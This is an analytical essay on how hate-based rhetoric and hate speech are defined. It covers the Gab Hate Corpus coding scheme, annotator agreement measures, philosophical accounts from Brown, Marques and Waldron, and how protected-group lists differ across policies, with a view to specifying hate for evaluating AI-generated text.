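# Hate-Based Rhetoric: Disputes over Its Definition and How to Specify It for AI-Generated Text

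## What hate-based rhetoric means and where the term comes from

Hate-based rhetoric is text that attacks the dignity of people, or calls for violence or exclusion against them, because of the group they belong to. The term comes from the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of social media posts that a team at the University of Southern California labeled by hand and first described in a 2018 preprint. "Hate speech" is an older and broader term for hostile expression about groups, and it has no single agreed definition in law, philosophy or computing. Researchers use such definitions to estimate how much hateful text people post and to train software that finds it. They now also use them to judge what language models write, although the team did not design the corpus for that purpose.

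Definitions of hate-based rhetoric differ on how to classify even ordinary sentences. Suppose someone posts this about an ethnic minority G: "I have nothing against group G, but a neighborhood goes downhill once they move in." The post contains no slur or threat, and it opens with a disclaimer.

*Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) counts a text as hate speech only if it is a deliberate attack, is directed at a specific group, and is motivated by aspects of that group's identity. Whether this post is a deliberate attack depends on whether the reader believes its disclaimer. The codebook behind *Decoding Digital Discourse Through Multimodal Text and Image Machine Learning Models* is much broader. It covers posts that directly or indirectly create hostility or prejudice, and annotators were also told to look for content that marginalizes people, even unintentionally. Under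 that wording, it is hard to argue that the post is not hateful.

Other definitions would not count the post as hate speech. In *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024), which covers tweets in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, a hateful tweet must first be offensive, meaning that it insults, threatens, mocks or disparages an individual. The post disparages no individual, so the guideline, read literally, labels it "neither", though this may not have been intended. Legal definitions are narrower still. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) points out that jurisdictions that regulate hate speech typically require incitement to discriminatory hatred against a legally protected group, and the post doesn't urge anyone to do anything. Estimates of how much hate a platform carries are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the annotators followed.

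### The Gab Hate Corpus

Gab is a social network that permits nearly anything, including hate speech, and has attracted many users who describe themselves as far-right. For *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*, Kennedy, Atari, Davani and colleagues (2022) took 27,665 posts from Gab and had at least three annotators label each one. They based their categories on legal precedent, earlier coding schemes, and definitions from psychology and sociology.

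Hateful posts are rare on most platforms, so researchers usually find them by searching for keywords. This produces datasets with many slurs but misses hostility expressed in plainer words. The Gab posts are instead a random sample from a public archive of the site, according to Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. Random sampling avoids the keyword problem, but the sample still represents only Gab.

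In *The (moral) language of hate*, several of the same researchers later explained why they did not call the category hate speech (Kennedy, Golazizian et al., 2023). They write that the term is ambiguous across legal, scientific and practical settings. United States law protects much expression that Canada, Germany and the Netherlands restrict, so an annotator deciding whether a post is "hate speech" may reasonably be unsure which country's law applies. The team took its definitions from the stricter countries and gave its own name to the resulting category, which is language that derogates, dehumanizes or incites violence against a protected social group.

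This settles the legal ambiguity by stipulation, which seems sensible. It doesn't help with the neighborhood post, which is hard to classify for reasons unrelated to jurisdiction. The new name also hasn't really replaced the old one. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) used the corpus in *Dealing with Disagreements*, where they called its category hate speech and described it in one sentence. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) repeats that sentence almost word for word.

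### The coding scheme

A one-sentence definition leaves out most of what the annotators had to decide. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account, translating the corpus paper and its coding manual into a structured specification. The coding scheme has two main labels, and a post can count as hate-based rhetoric under either.

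The first is an assault on human dignity, which the team elsewhere calls human degradation. A post gets this label if it asserts or implies that a group is inferior in intelligence, genetics or some other human quality, compares the group to something less than human, or uses a slur to wound. Stirring up hatred through a stereotype or a historical or political allusion also qualifies if the annotator can confidently assess what the speaker intended. The label also covers support for a supremacist ideology and the claim that immigrants should go back to their own country, but not casual or colloquial uses of a slur.

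The second label, a call for violence, covers endorsements of killing, exclusion or segregation if the post targets people because of their group. A post about a named politician that regrets that the country no longer hangs traitors does not qualify, because the writer is objecting to what the politician did. In unclear cases, the annotator considers how the audience most likely to react would have understood the words at the time.

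The scheme's two labels cause problems because they rest on different tests and overlap. The dignity label depends largely on what the speaker meant, and the violence label on how the audience understood it. Advocacy of a segregated society appears under both labels, and the definitions do not say which takes priority. The overlap is harmless for many users because they merge the two labels into a single "hate" category, as Kennedy, Jin and colleagues did in 2020. Anyone who wants to count calls for violence separately first has to decide which label applies to such advocacy.

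Vulgar or offensive language has a separate label. Profanity and personal insults count as hate-based rhetoric only when they degrade a group for its characteristics or attack an individual for belonging to one. A post can also be hateful without using vulgar language.

Annotators also record how the post makes its point. Explicit framing is unambiguous in its potential to be hateful. Implicit framing works through irony, sarcasm or metaphor and tends to lack openly hateful words. Finally they mark the type of target, from eight:

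- race or ethnicity
- nationality or region
- gender
- religion or spiritual belief
- sexual orientation
- ideology
- political identification
- mental or physical health status

Ideology and political identification are the surprising entries, since many lists of protected groups omit them.

Parts of the manual are easy to apply to the neighborhood post. The target is an ethnic group, the framing is implicit, and there is no vulgarity or call for violence. It is harder for an annotator to tell with confidence, from one sentence, whether the poster was using a harmful stereotype to stir up hatred, and two people could apply the manual faithfully and still disagree.

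### Annotators and their agreement

In annotation, people (or, increasingly, models) label texts one at a time according to written guidelines. The Gab corpus annotators trained with the coding guide and had to pass a test on it before labeling posts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count 18 annotators and 86,529 judgments, an average of 3.13 per post. The number of posts per annotator varied widely, with a mean of about 4,800 and a standard deviation of nearly 3,200. In its 2023 study, the corpus team gave each post the majority label and resolved ties as hateful.

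How far did the annotators agree? Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two people who mark almost everything "not hateful" will agree most of the time by luck. Researchers therefore report a kappa score, which subtracts the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of posts on which the annotators agree and $P_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts and disagree on 12 of them, each flagging six that the other does not:

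| | Both say hateful | Both say not hateful | $P_o$ | $P_e$ | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate is rare | 4 | 84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Hate is common | 44 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The two rows have identical raw agreement but very different kappas. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) had the same problem with rare moral labels and also reported an adjusted kappa that compensates for prevalence. With two annotators and two labels, the adjusted kappa is $2P_o - 1$, which gives 0.76 in both rows. But it can overstate how well annotators agree on which posts are hateful, which is the agreement that matters for finding such posts. In the first row, 16 posts were flagged by at least one annotator and four of those by both.

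*Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 for the hate label in the Gab corpus, the lowest of the seven datasets it compares. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement related to kappa that can be used when different people label different posts. The paper also classes the corpus as prescriptive, meaning that its guidelines discourage annotators from relying on personal opinion. Annotators therefore still disagreed a great deal despite a long manual and a qualifying test. The rarity of hateful posts probably explains part of the low score, but I would be surprised if it explained all of it.

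Agreement is higher in other projects, but still not high. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.50 for sorting tweets in several languages into hateful, offensive and neutral. For tweets labeled hateful, agreement on whether the hate was violent averaged 0.67. The data and measures differ from those for Gab, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that people recognize violent hate more readily than hate in general.

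Some of the posts that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues print illustrate the disagreement. All the annotators who read a post calling the people of an entire nation mongrels labeled it hateful. A third of those who read a post wanting traitors shot called it hateful, as did a quarter of those who read a question about whether members of a political party were guilty of treason. Two thirds applied the label to a vulgar remark saying that nobody cares anymore, which mentions no group at all. Under the manual, that last label looks like a clear mistake unless the annotators knew something about the context, but the majority vote made it the official label.

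Mistakes don't fully explain the disagreement among annotators either. The same researchers trained one classifier on the majority labels and another to predict each annotator's labels separately and then take a vote. The second matched the majority labels better, with an F1 score (which penalizes both misses and false alarms) of 59.5 out of 100, against 57.3 for the first. The gain is small, but it is what one would expect if annotators consistently applied somewhat different standards, and random mistakes would not produce it.

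In the 2020 paper by Kennedy and colleagues, the training set has 2,027 posts labeled as hateful out of 24,353, or 8.3%. The test set has 372 out of 1,586, a much higher share, because they balanced it by type of target. Pooling the two sets gives an estimate of 9.2% for the whole corpus, though about 1,700 of its posts are in neither set. The posts come from a site that researchers chose partly for its high rate of hate speech.

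### Offensive language, toxicity, harassment and hate crime

Computing papers often don't distinguish between these terms. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of datasets, uses "hate speech dataset" to also cover collections of abusive and offensive language and, to a lesser extent, harassment and cyberbullying. Even *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* extends "hate speech" to abusive and toxic language in a note. The terms are worth distinguishing because each covers a different set of texts or acts.

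Offensive language is language likely to insult or upset people, whatever its subject. A string of obscenities about a late train offends some readers but attacks no group. Toxicity is a looser term from content moderation, and it usually means that a comment is rude or hostile enough to spoil a conversation. "Only a moron would write a comment like yours" is toxic, but it doesn't attack a group either. The neighborhood post attacks group G in a mild tone, so a filter that looks for rudeness could easily let it through.

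Harassment is hostility toward a particular person, often repeated. *Analyzing and learning the language for different types of harassment* covers racial and sexual harassment, but also harassment over appearance and intellect. Someone who messages a coworker every night to mock their teeth is harassing them, even though the messages aren't about a group the coworker belongs to. If the messages mocked the coworker for belonging to group G, they would also be hate-based rhetoric.

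A hate crime is a criminal offense committed because of the victim's group. Smashing a community center's windows because the center belongs to group G is a hate crime, even if the offender says nothing. A post praising the attack is hate-based rhetoric, and whether it is also illegal depends on the country.

### Why the concept matters for language models

Language models produce far more text than people can read, so developers and researchers often check it with a classifier or a judge model (a language model that labels or scores text). These tools need a definition and labeled examples, and many of the available examples are posts that people wrote. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, used 2,000 posts from the Gab corpus to test specifications of hate-based rhetoric meant for AI systems. Such posts are a doubtful fit for AI-generated text, because the corpus's labels presuppose a speaker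 whose intentions an annotator can assess and an audience on a particular site at a particular time. A classifier can also learn patterns specific to the site along with the concept of hate-based rhetoric. Kennedy and colleagues showed this in 2020 by training a standard language classifier on the Gab labels and running it on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention groups by name. They assumed the articles were free of hate apart from quotations, but the classifier wrongly flagged about 22% of them. A minority group's name is a fair predictor of hateful content on Gab but usually not in a newspaper, and much of what people ask language models to write is closer to newspaper writing.

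## Rival accounts of what makes speech hateful

The guidelines in the previous section differ partly because they use different criteria. One refers to the writer's motive, another to human dignity, and several to violence. Philosophers and legal scholars have defended each of these as the feature that makes speech hateful, and have proposed a fourth, the subordination of an already disadvantaged group.

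These writers were not all answering the same question. American legal scholars coined the term "hate speech" in the late 1980s, and Mari Matsuda used it in a 1989 article to show how the law failed victims of racist speech. People with no professional interest in law have since adopted it. In *What Is Hate Speech?*, Brown (2017) therefore separates the legal concept from the ordinary one and focuses on the latter. Several of the other writers set out to explain or defend laws, and a definition that suits a criminal court may be too narrow for a content moderator.

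### The speaker's hatred

The simplest account takes the name literally. Brown, who rejects it, reconstructs it along these lines:

1. The term "hate speech" gets its meaning from the words "hate" and "speech".
2. "Hate" has its usual meaning here: intense dislike or hostility, sometimes with an urge to banish or destroy its object.
3. So a text is hate speech if it concerns members of a protected group and involves hatred, and not otherwise.

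"Involves hatred" could mean four things. The audience might hate the speech, the speaker might act from hatred, the speech might stir up hatred in others, or it might express the speaker's own hatred. Against the first three readings, Brown argues that hatred is neither sufficient nor necessary:

| Where the hatred lies | Hatred, but not hate speech | Hate speech, but no hatred |
|---|---|---|
| The audience's reaction | A politician in a racist society argues for equal rights, and many listeners hate the speech | A politician hints at innate racial differences so subtly that nobody hates the speech |
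| The speaker's motive | A judge who hates Black citizens grants them the vote because he expects it to ruin them | A shopkeeper who admires Jews spreads lies about them to take customers from Jewish competitors |
| The feelings stirred up | A British politician writes a measured article about Muslim veils, and it sets off hostility to Muslims | A white student calls a Black student a racial slur with nobody else around |

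The fourth reading is the most plausible, and here Brown argues only that hatred is not necessary for hate speech. A preacher may, out of religious conviction, tell people entering a gay social club that they will go to hell unless they repent. A scientist may report that Black Americans have lower average IQs than white Americans because he sincerely believes it. Someone may use insults for disabled people out of contempt, regarding them as too far beneath him to be worth hating. A group of husbands may trade demeaning stereotypes about women without hating their wives. Brown thinks people can intelligibly call all four hate speech.

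A defender of the literal account can deny this. Brown replies that a person could call the scientist's statement hate speech and add that it probably expressed no hatred, without sounding confused. That seems right, but it rests on Brown's own sense of the language, and he reports no survey of how people use the term. The shopkeeper and the student with the slur are stronger examples than the husbands, because it is harder to deny that the shopkeeper and the student engage in hate speech.

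Brown also argues on practical grounds that defining hate speech as an outpouring of hatred makes it look like a symptom of mental illness, and makes laws against it look like attempts to control people's feelings. These are reasons to want a different definition, but they don't show what people currently mean by the term.

### Expressing hatred without feeling it

The best reply to Brown keeps hatred central to hate speech without requiring the speaker to feel it. A condolence card expresses sympathy even if the sender has none. Marques (2022) argues in *The Expression of Hate in Hate Speech* that hate speech can likewise express hatred that the speaker does not feel.

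The argument starts with slurs. Suppose someone remarks that a certain man likes a television channel, and refers to him by a slur for group G. Listeners may agree about the channel and still reject the remark. On Marques's view, they are rejecting something the remark takes for granted, namely that contempt is a fitting response to group G. If they let the remark pass, they may begin to take this for granted too. Marques then extends the argument from contempt to hatred:

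1. Emotions fit some objects and not others. Fear fits dangerous things, contempt fits people who are beneath equal consideration (if anyone is), and hatred fits people who are malicious.
2. Speech can presuppose that an emotion fits its object, whatever the speaker feels.
3. Hate speech presupposes that hatred fits the members of group G because they belong to G.
4. So hate speech expresses hatred, and it makes hatred of G seem normal to listeners who accept it.

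The argument depends most on the third premise. Marques supports it mainly with paradigm cases, above all the propaganda against Tutsis that preceded the Rwandan genocide, and with psychological research on hatred between groups. That research describes hatred as a lasting view that the other group is malicious, often with a wish to exclude or destroy it.

This version works well for two of Brown's examples. The judge's ruling presents nobody as deserving hatred, so it is not hate speech. The shopkeeper's lies may well present Jews as malicious, so they can be hate speech even though he admires Jews.

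Marques's account has more difficulty with Brown's other examples. Marques finds disgust, contempt and anger in the preacher's words, and one psychological hypothesis treats these as the basic elements of hatred. But Marques also distinguishes contempt from hatred by what each implies about its object, so contempt alone should not be enough to make speech hateful. Marques suggests that the scientist's statement may belong in a separate category of discriminatory speech, and that sexist talk among husbands need not be hate speech.

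The dispute with Brown is now partly about whether to use one label or several, but the choice affects what annotators include. The Gab Hate Corpus counts assertions that a group is inferior as hate-based rhetoric, and many of these express contempt more clearly than hatred. An annotator who followed Marques strictly would have to leave some of them out.

### An attack on equal standing

Waldron (2010), in *Dignity and Defamation*, finds the word "hate" distracting because it directs attention to the passions behind a text. Waldron, a legal philosopher, is more concerned with what the text does to its targets' place in society. He developed the view in these lectures and then in a book, *The Harm in Hate Speech*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

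1. Every member of a society has a claim to equal standing, with the same liberties and protections as everyone else.
2. People also need assurance that others will respect this standing as they go about their lives. The assurance is a public good, and it depends partly on what people see around them.
3. Posters, leaflets and other lasting public statements that group G is unworthy of equal citizenship attack that standing and weaken the assurance.
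4. So these statements wrong the members of G, whatever their authors feel.

Waldron calls this standing "dignity", which he defines as "one's status as a member of society in good standing" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Harm in Hate Speech*). He compares hate speech to libel. Ordinary libel damages one person's reputation, while group libel damages the basic reputation that all members of a group need to live as equals.

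Waldron also separates an attack on dignity from mere offense. NYU Law's summary of *The Harm in Hate Speech* gives the example of a newspaper cartoon that depicts a religious leader as a terrorist. Believers may find it deeply offensive, but on Waldron's view it does not libel them as a group. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, since some readers will take the cartoon as a claim about everyone who follows that leader.

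The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hate Speech* objects that the account may cover too much, since it could include any speech that questions a group's basic standing, even contentious political speech. Waldron would limit legal bans to matters that a society has settled, such as race, and leave current controversies open. This may be a sensible rule for legislators, but as a definition of hate speech it would oddly imply that the same leaflet becomes hate speech on the day the society settles the question.

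It is also unclear whether hate speech damages dignity. Seglow (2016) examines this doubt and proposes turning from dignity to the related idea of self-respect. If people simply have equal standing, denying it in a leaflet cannot take it away. Waldron can answer that the leaflet damages people's assurance, since they may keep all their rights and still doubt that their neighbors will honor them.

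That answer makes the question partly empirical, and Waldron says he will not try to show that hate speech laws reduce discrimination or violence. There is some evidence on the harm itself. Katharine Gelber and Luke McNamara interviewed targets of racist speech and found that the harms often last, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is much harder to say how much any one poster contributes.

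Waldron's emphasis on printed and posted words also makes his account a poor fit for brief, private speech, such as the slur the student used with nobody around. The Encyclopedia separates "assaultive" hate speech, which a speaker directs at a target, from "propagandistic" hate speech, which often circulates among people outside the target group. Waldron writes mostly about propagandistic speech, while *Words That Wound* (1993), by Matsuda and others, deals more with assaultive speech and the fear and distress it causes.

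### Subordination of a disadvantaged group

Matsuda also thought that the position of the target group matters. Brown reports that she counted it as hate speech when white workers hung a noose in a Black colleague's work area. She saw an angry, hateful poem by a member of a historically subjugated group as part of a victim's struggle for identity. Both are hostile, so the difference lies in the social relations around them.

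Other philosophers have tried to explain how words can keep a group in its place. They draw on J. L. Austin, who distinguished the illocutionary act, what a person does in saying something, from the perlocutionary effect, what the saying brings about. An employer who says "You're fired" ends someone's employment in saying it, and the worker's distress is a further effect. In outline, the argument is this:

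1. Some utterances rank people or change what they may do. A "Whites Only" sign at a hotel enacts a rule, whether or not anyone feels hurt by it.
2. Speech against a group that a society already treats as inferior can do the same. It can rank the group's members below others, make discrimination against them legitimate, or deprive them of powers.
3. To do this to people unjustly is to subordinate them.
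4. So hate speech is itself an act of subordination, in addition to any harm that follows from it.

Rae Langton first made this kind of argument about pornography and later applied it to racist speech. The hotel sign is Mary Kate McGowan's example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she uses it partly to make a legal argument that, because American law already prohibits the sign, courts could restrict any racist speech that is the same kind of act without first weighing the costs and benefits of free speech. Gelber likewise defines hate speech as an act of discrimination that denies its targets equal opportunities and rights.

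A hotel owner has the authority to make rules for the hotel, but most people who shout abuse have no such authority. McGowan later replied that ordinary speakers can still change the rules of a particular interaction. If a passenger on a crowded subway car tells another to go home because "your kind" is unwelcome, the remark may make it acceptable in that interaction to attack the person addressed.

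Marques doubts that this happens so easily. Someone who rudely shouts for coffee in a busy office does not make rudeness acceptable just because nobody answers, and the silence may even be a rebuke. A defender of McGowan can rightly reply that silence sometimes works as a rebuke and sometimes as permission, but then nobody can classify the remark without knowing how the other passengers took it.

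Marques also objects to the claim that the speech is harmful in itself. McGowan imagines an employer who announces that the company will no longer hire people with red hair. Marques points out that the same rule might be fair for lifeguards on an equatorial island, where people prone to skin cancer should avoid the sun. The harm therefore depends on circumstances outside the words. Most defenders could accept this, since existing disadvantage is already part of their account, but they would then have to weaken the claim that the speech is harmful "in itself". The Encyclopedia reports a related doubt about Austin's distinction. An act of ranking may be incomplete until an audience accepts it, which would make the act hard to separate from its effects.

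Marques's main counterexample is Rwanda, where Tutsis had held more power and status than Hutus for centuries, first under Tutsi monarchies and then under colonial rule. Marques argues that an account requiring existing disadvantage therefore excludes anti-Tutsi rhetoric, one of the clearest cases of hate speech. The objection is weaker than it looks because Hutu-led governments had ruled Rwanda since independence in 1962, more than thirty years before the genocide. Still, defenders of the account must say how recent a group's disadvantage has to be, and whether wealth or past privilege can cancel it.

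### A raised risk of violence

Susan Benesch starts from mass violence and asks what sort of speech helps to bring it about. She calls this dangerous speech. Marques describes the version that Benesch developed with Jonathan Maynard, in which dangerous speech is speech that can encourage an audience to approve of violence. As an argument, it comes to something like this:

1. Mass violence against a group is more likely when many people approve of it.
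2. Some kinds of speech can encourage that approval, and they look much alike from one country to another.
3. They have this effect only in certain circumstances.
4. So whether speech is dangerous depends on its likely effect on a particular audience, whatever the speaker feels.

Dangerous speech is better understood as a category that overlaps with hate speech but matters for different reasons. Maynard and Benesch did not offer it as a definition of hate speech, and it would make a poor one. It would exclude the student with the slur, who had no audience to win over. It would also include speech against people outside protected groups, who Marques notes are often the targets of dangerous speech.

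The account is attractive because it focuses on a harm that nearly everyone wants to prevent, but it is hard to predict which speech will lead to violence. People study Rwanda because a genocide followed the propaganda, and Marques acknowledges that not all hate propaganda leads to such violence. Judging a text in advance requires knowing a good deal about the audience and how close the society already is to violence. Legal tests for incitement face the same problem and add their own requirements, which a later section covers.

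### Hate speech as a family of cases

In the second part of *What Is Hate Speech?* (2017), Brown concludes that no single feature makes speech hateful. He calls hate speech a "family resemblance" concept, an idea he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that no one feature is common to all games. Chess and tennis both have a winner, and tennis and catch both use a ball, but catch has no winner. Similarly, a racist insult resembles a homophobic insult in form, and the homophobic insult has the same target as a call to attack gay people.

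People learn a concept like hate speech from examples. They begin with cases that any competent speaker would accept and extend the term to others that seem similar enough. Brown thinks Matsuda did this. Her first examples all involved racism, but she then applied the term to speech against gay men and lesbians as well.

Hate speech could be defined by a list, as speech that insults, degrades, defames, incites, and so on, just as "jade" means either nephrite or jadeite. Brown objects that nobody could finish the list, because people keep applying the term "hate speech" to things the list leaves out. A list also doesn't explain why its items belong together when other possible items do not.

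The opposite worry is that the concept has no limits, since all speech resembles hate speech in being speech. Brown answers that people learn which similarities matter by using the term with others, who correct them when they misuse it. This explains how usage stays fairly orderly, but it helps little when two competent speakers disagree about whether a new case is similar enough, as annotators often do.

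Brown suggests studying hate speech with experiments like those of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people asked for an example of furniture name a chair more often than a lamp. Such experiments could show whether ordinary speakers regard incitement as a central example of hate speech, as lawmakers often do, or think first of slurs.

Brown's conclusion also has limits. He accepts that courts need precise definitions of specific offenses such as incitement to hatred, and he thinks people are more likely to agree on a definition for one kind of hate speech than for all of it. A later section discusses whether this leaves room for a detailed specification of a contested concept.

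His general view has found support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans toward it and regards the search for a universal definition as futile. Brown and Sinclair (2023), in *Prototypical Examples of Hate Speech*, return to Matsuda's original examples and ask what makes them typical. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech*, from the same book, considers abandoning, replacing or narrowing the term, but argues for understanding it better instead. Marques still thinks there is one phenomenon to explain, but concedes that tying it to hatred is currently unpopular.

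### Three test cases

Three invented examples show how much the choice of account matters. In the first, a writer publishes a calm article, full of bad statistics, claiming that group G is naturally inferior. In the second, a driver screams "worthless idiot" at a stranger from group G but doesn't mention the group. In the third, a sticker reads "Keep our town ours" and gives the web address of a movement that wants to expel group G. Members of G assume it is a protest against property developers and feel no alarm, but several young men visit the site and join the movement.

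The table applies each account to these cases. Its last row treats a raised risk of violence as if it were a definition.

| Account | Calm article | Angry insult | Recruiting sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's hatred | Only if the writer hates G | Possibly, if the driver hates G | Only if its author hates G |
| Expression of hatred | Probably not | No | Only if it presents G as deserving hatred |
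| Attack on equal standing | Usually | No | Only once people understand it |
| Subordination | Yes, if G is disadvantaged | Probably not | Yes, if it makes excluding G more acceptable |
| Risk of violence | Rarely | No | Yes, if recruits may turn violent |

The article is the strongest evidence against the literal account. Its author might be vain, paid, or simply wrong, but the article's message about group G is the same in each case. The article does not fit Waldron's account perfectly either, because a reader could believe that G is less intelligent on average and still think that its members deserve equal rights. The attack on their standing depends on a further inference from inferior ability to inferior status, which the writer may leave to the reader. In a society where people have often made that inference, it is reasonable to hold the writer responsible for inviting it.

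Brown compares an angry insult that mentions no group with the same insult plus a racial slur, and observes that people are more likely to call the second one hate speech. Only the first account might count the insult without the slur as hate speech, and only if it goes by motive. Two drivers could then shout identical words at the same man, and only one would be engaging in hate speech, because of a hatred his words did not reveal. This is a good reason for anyone who labels text to set motive aside.

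The sticker is the hardest case. On Waldron's account, it does little harm while members of G misread it, because they still feel secure. If a newspaper later explains what the movement wants, the same sticker begins to threaten them. The risk account supports an objection from the start, but only if someone knows who is reading the sticker and what the movement asks its recruits to do.

### What a reader has to know

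The literal account requires knowledge of the speaker's mind, which a text rarely provides. Readers can sometimes infer it, and Brown notes that some people treat Holocaust denial as proof of hatred because they think nobody could otherwise misread the evidence so badly. But he also notes that speakers sometimes say they don't hate the group they are about to attack, as the writer of the neighborhood post did, so what speakers say about their own feelings is weak evidence.

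Marques's version is the easiest to apply to a text on its own because it depends mostly on the words and what they conventionally imply, though a reader still has to recognize slurs and coded phrases. Waldron's account also depends on the social setting, specifically whether the statement is public and lasting and what people in that society would take it to mean about the targeted group. The subordination account requires knowing more about the setting, including who holds power, whether the speaker has any authority, and whether anyone objected. To judge the risk of violence, a reader needs to know the likely audience and what it is ready to do.

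The Gab manual mixes these accounts. Its dignity label sounds like Waldron's account but depends partly on the speaker's intention, which is irrelevant in Waldron's account. Its test for unclear calls to violence is closer to Benesch's account.

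## Which groups count as targets

Any definition of hate speech as an attack on a group needs a rule for which groups qualify. Suppose a post calls homeless people vermin and urges residents to drive them out of town. The post dehumanizes people and calls for their exclusion, so under most definitions, whether it counts as hate speech depends only on whether homeless people qualify as a target group.

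Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy settles this with a closed list. It prohibits direct attacks on people based on ten characteristics. Homelessness is not one of them, so the post is not hateful conduct under the policy, though another rule may still forbid it. The UN's 2019 strategy uses an open list. Its definition, reproduced in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, names seven characteristics and then adds "or other identity factor", so whoever applies it has to decide whether homelessness is such a factor.

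A general test can also replace the list. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) compares 20 definitions and recommends asking whether the text attacks people over inherent characteristics attributed to a group and shared by its members. Homelessness isn't inherent, so the post seems to fail the test. But an optional extension of the paper's definition gives social status as an example of such a characteristic, so the post probably passes if the extension is used.

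### Lists or a general test

Melis and colleagues prefer a general test because they think defining hate speech by "protected groups" is circular. They argue that readers need a second definition, of protected groups, to apply the first, and that this second definition varies with culture, law and people's sensitivities. Researchers could still list groups in a definition, but the list would not determine what counts as hate speech.

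Most definitions that use the term "protected group" are not circular. They are circular only if the term means a group that hate speech rules protect. If it means a group covered by a particular country's discrimination law, readers can apply the definition, but they will get different answers in different countries. Listing the protected groups fixes both problems, but it doesn't explain why those groups belong on the list, which is the stronger part of the circularity objection.

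The main advantages of a list are that people can predict how it will apply and check it afterwards. Two annotators who disagree about whether a joke is malicious can still agree on whether caste is on the list. Outsiders can also notice when the list changes. Tubefilter's *YouTube’s removal of “gender identity” from hate speech rules* (April 2025) reported that YouTube had quietly dropped "gender identity" from its protected groups. Critics could object to the edit because the earlier version had named gender identity explicitly. If the policy had referred only to "identity", they would have had no change in wording to point to.

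Explicit lists also make mistakes easy to find and fix. Agarwal and colleagues had a group of language-model agents draft a specification of hate-based rhetoric. Its definition of a protected characteristic includes caste and language but not class or migration status, while its list of possible targets includes class and migration status but not language.

The argument against closed lists is that they leave people out. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Bäumler, Blöcher et al., 2025) advises against narrowing the groups that can be targets, because such limits often reflect one culture and new targets can emerge. Victims of major violent events and their relatives, whom YouTube's *Hate speech policy* protects, are probably an example of a new target. Few people would have thought to list them before conspiracy theorists began harassing the families of shooting victims.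 Platforms can add such groups to a list, but they usually do so only after people have been attacked.

A general test can cover a new target immediately, but the wording that Melis and colleagues propose is hard to apply. People can change their religion or nationality, so neither is "inherent" in the way ancestry is. It is also unclear which characteristic the test refers to. If a post claims that members of group G are greedy, the characteristic "attributed" to them might be greed or membership of G, and only membership is common to them all.

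Canadian equality law handles the first problem better. Its list of grounds is open, and courts add a ground if people cannot change the characteristic or could change it only with unacceptable harm to their identity. This test covers religion without covering every hobby. It would work well as a rule for adding entries to a list, which annotators could then apply without repeating the test for each post.

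### Four lists compared

The table compares two international definitions with those of the Gab Hate Corpus and a current platform policy. The Gab column follows the version of the coding manual in Agarwal and colleagues. The Council of Europe column comes from its 2022 recommendation on combating hate speech, which covers "real or attributed" characteristics "such as" those it names. "Not named" means the definition doesn't list the characteristic, though an open list might still cover it.

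| | United Nations, 2019 | Council of Europe, 2022 | Gab Hate Corpus | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of list | Open | Open | Eight fixed types | Closed |
| Race or ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nationality | Yes | Yes | Yes, and region | National origin |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex or gender | Gender | Sex | Gender | Sex |
| Gender identity | Not named | Yes | Under gender | Yes |
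| Sexual orientation | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability or illness | Not named | Disability | Mental or physical health | Disability, serious disease |
| Age | Not named | Yes | No | Only with another characteristic |
| Caste or class | Descent | Not named | No | Caste |
| Migration status | Not named | Not named | No separate type | Most severe attacks only |
| Political views | Not named | Not named | Yes | No |

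All four agree on race, nationality and religion. Most of the disagreement is in the bottom four rows and over gender identity.

**Political views.** One reason to include ideology and political identification, as the Gab types do, is that people dehumanize their political opponents and call for them to be killed. But harsh attacks on parties and movements are a normal part of democratic argument. Read literally, the manual would also count a post calling neo-Nazis vermin, because the post compares people who share an ideology to something subhuman. Anyone reusing the Gab labels for a system that doesn't protect political views should first separate out the posts that target those views, if the target labels allow it.

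**Migration status.** YouTube protects immigration status in full. Meta protects refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers only from the most severe attacks. The reason for a weaker rule is that people need to be able to argue about who should be let in. But a platform can protect that debate by exempting criticism of policy, without also permitting insults to migrants. Baider and Gregoriu, in *Annotating linguistic features of extreme narratives*, describe moderation rules that permitted some insults. Because migrants were only a "quasi-protected category", moderators left up the statement that migrants are filthy but deleted the statement that they are filth. They did not allow the statement that all English people are dirty, because nationality had full protection. The distinction between an insult and a dehumanizing metaphor is real, but it's hard to see why the English should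 need more protection from the insult than refugees do.

**Caste and class.** Including caste is easier to justify than including class, because people inherit caste and others use it to exclude them. The UN list doesn't use the word, but UN human rights bodies read "descent" as including caste. The specification that the agents drafted for Agarwal and colleagues covers both caste and class, and one of its examples of hate is a call to sterilize poor people. But if including class protects the poor, it seems to protect the rich as well, and then much ordinary economic protest comes close to counting as hate.

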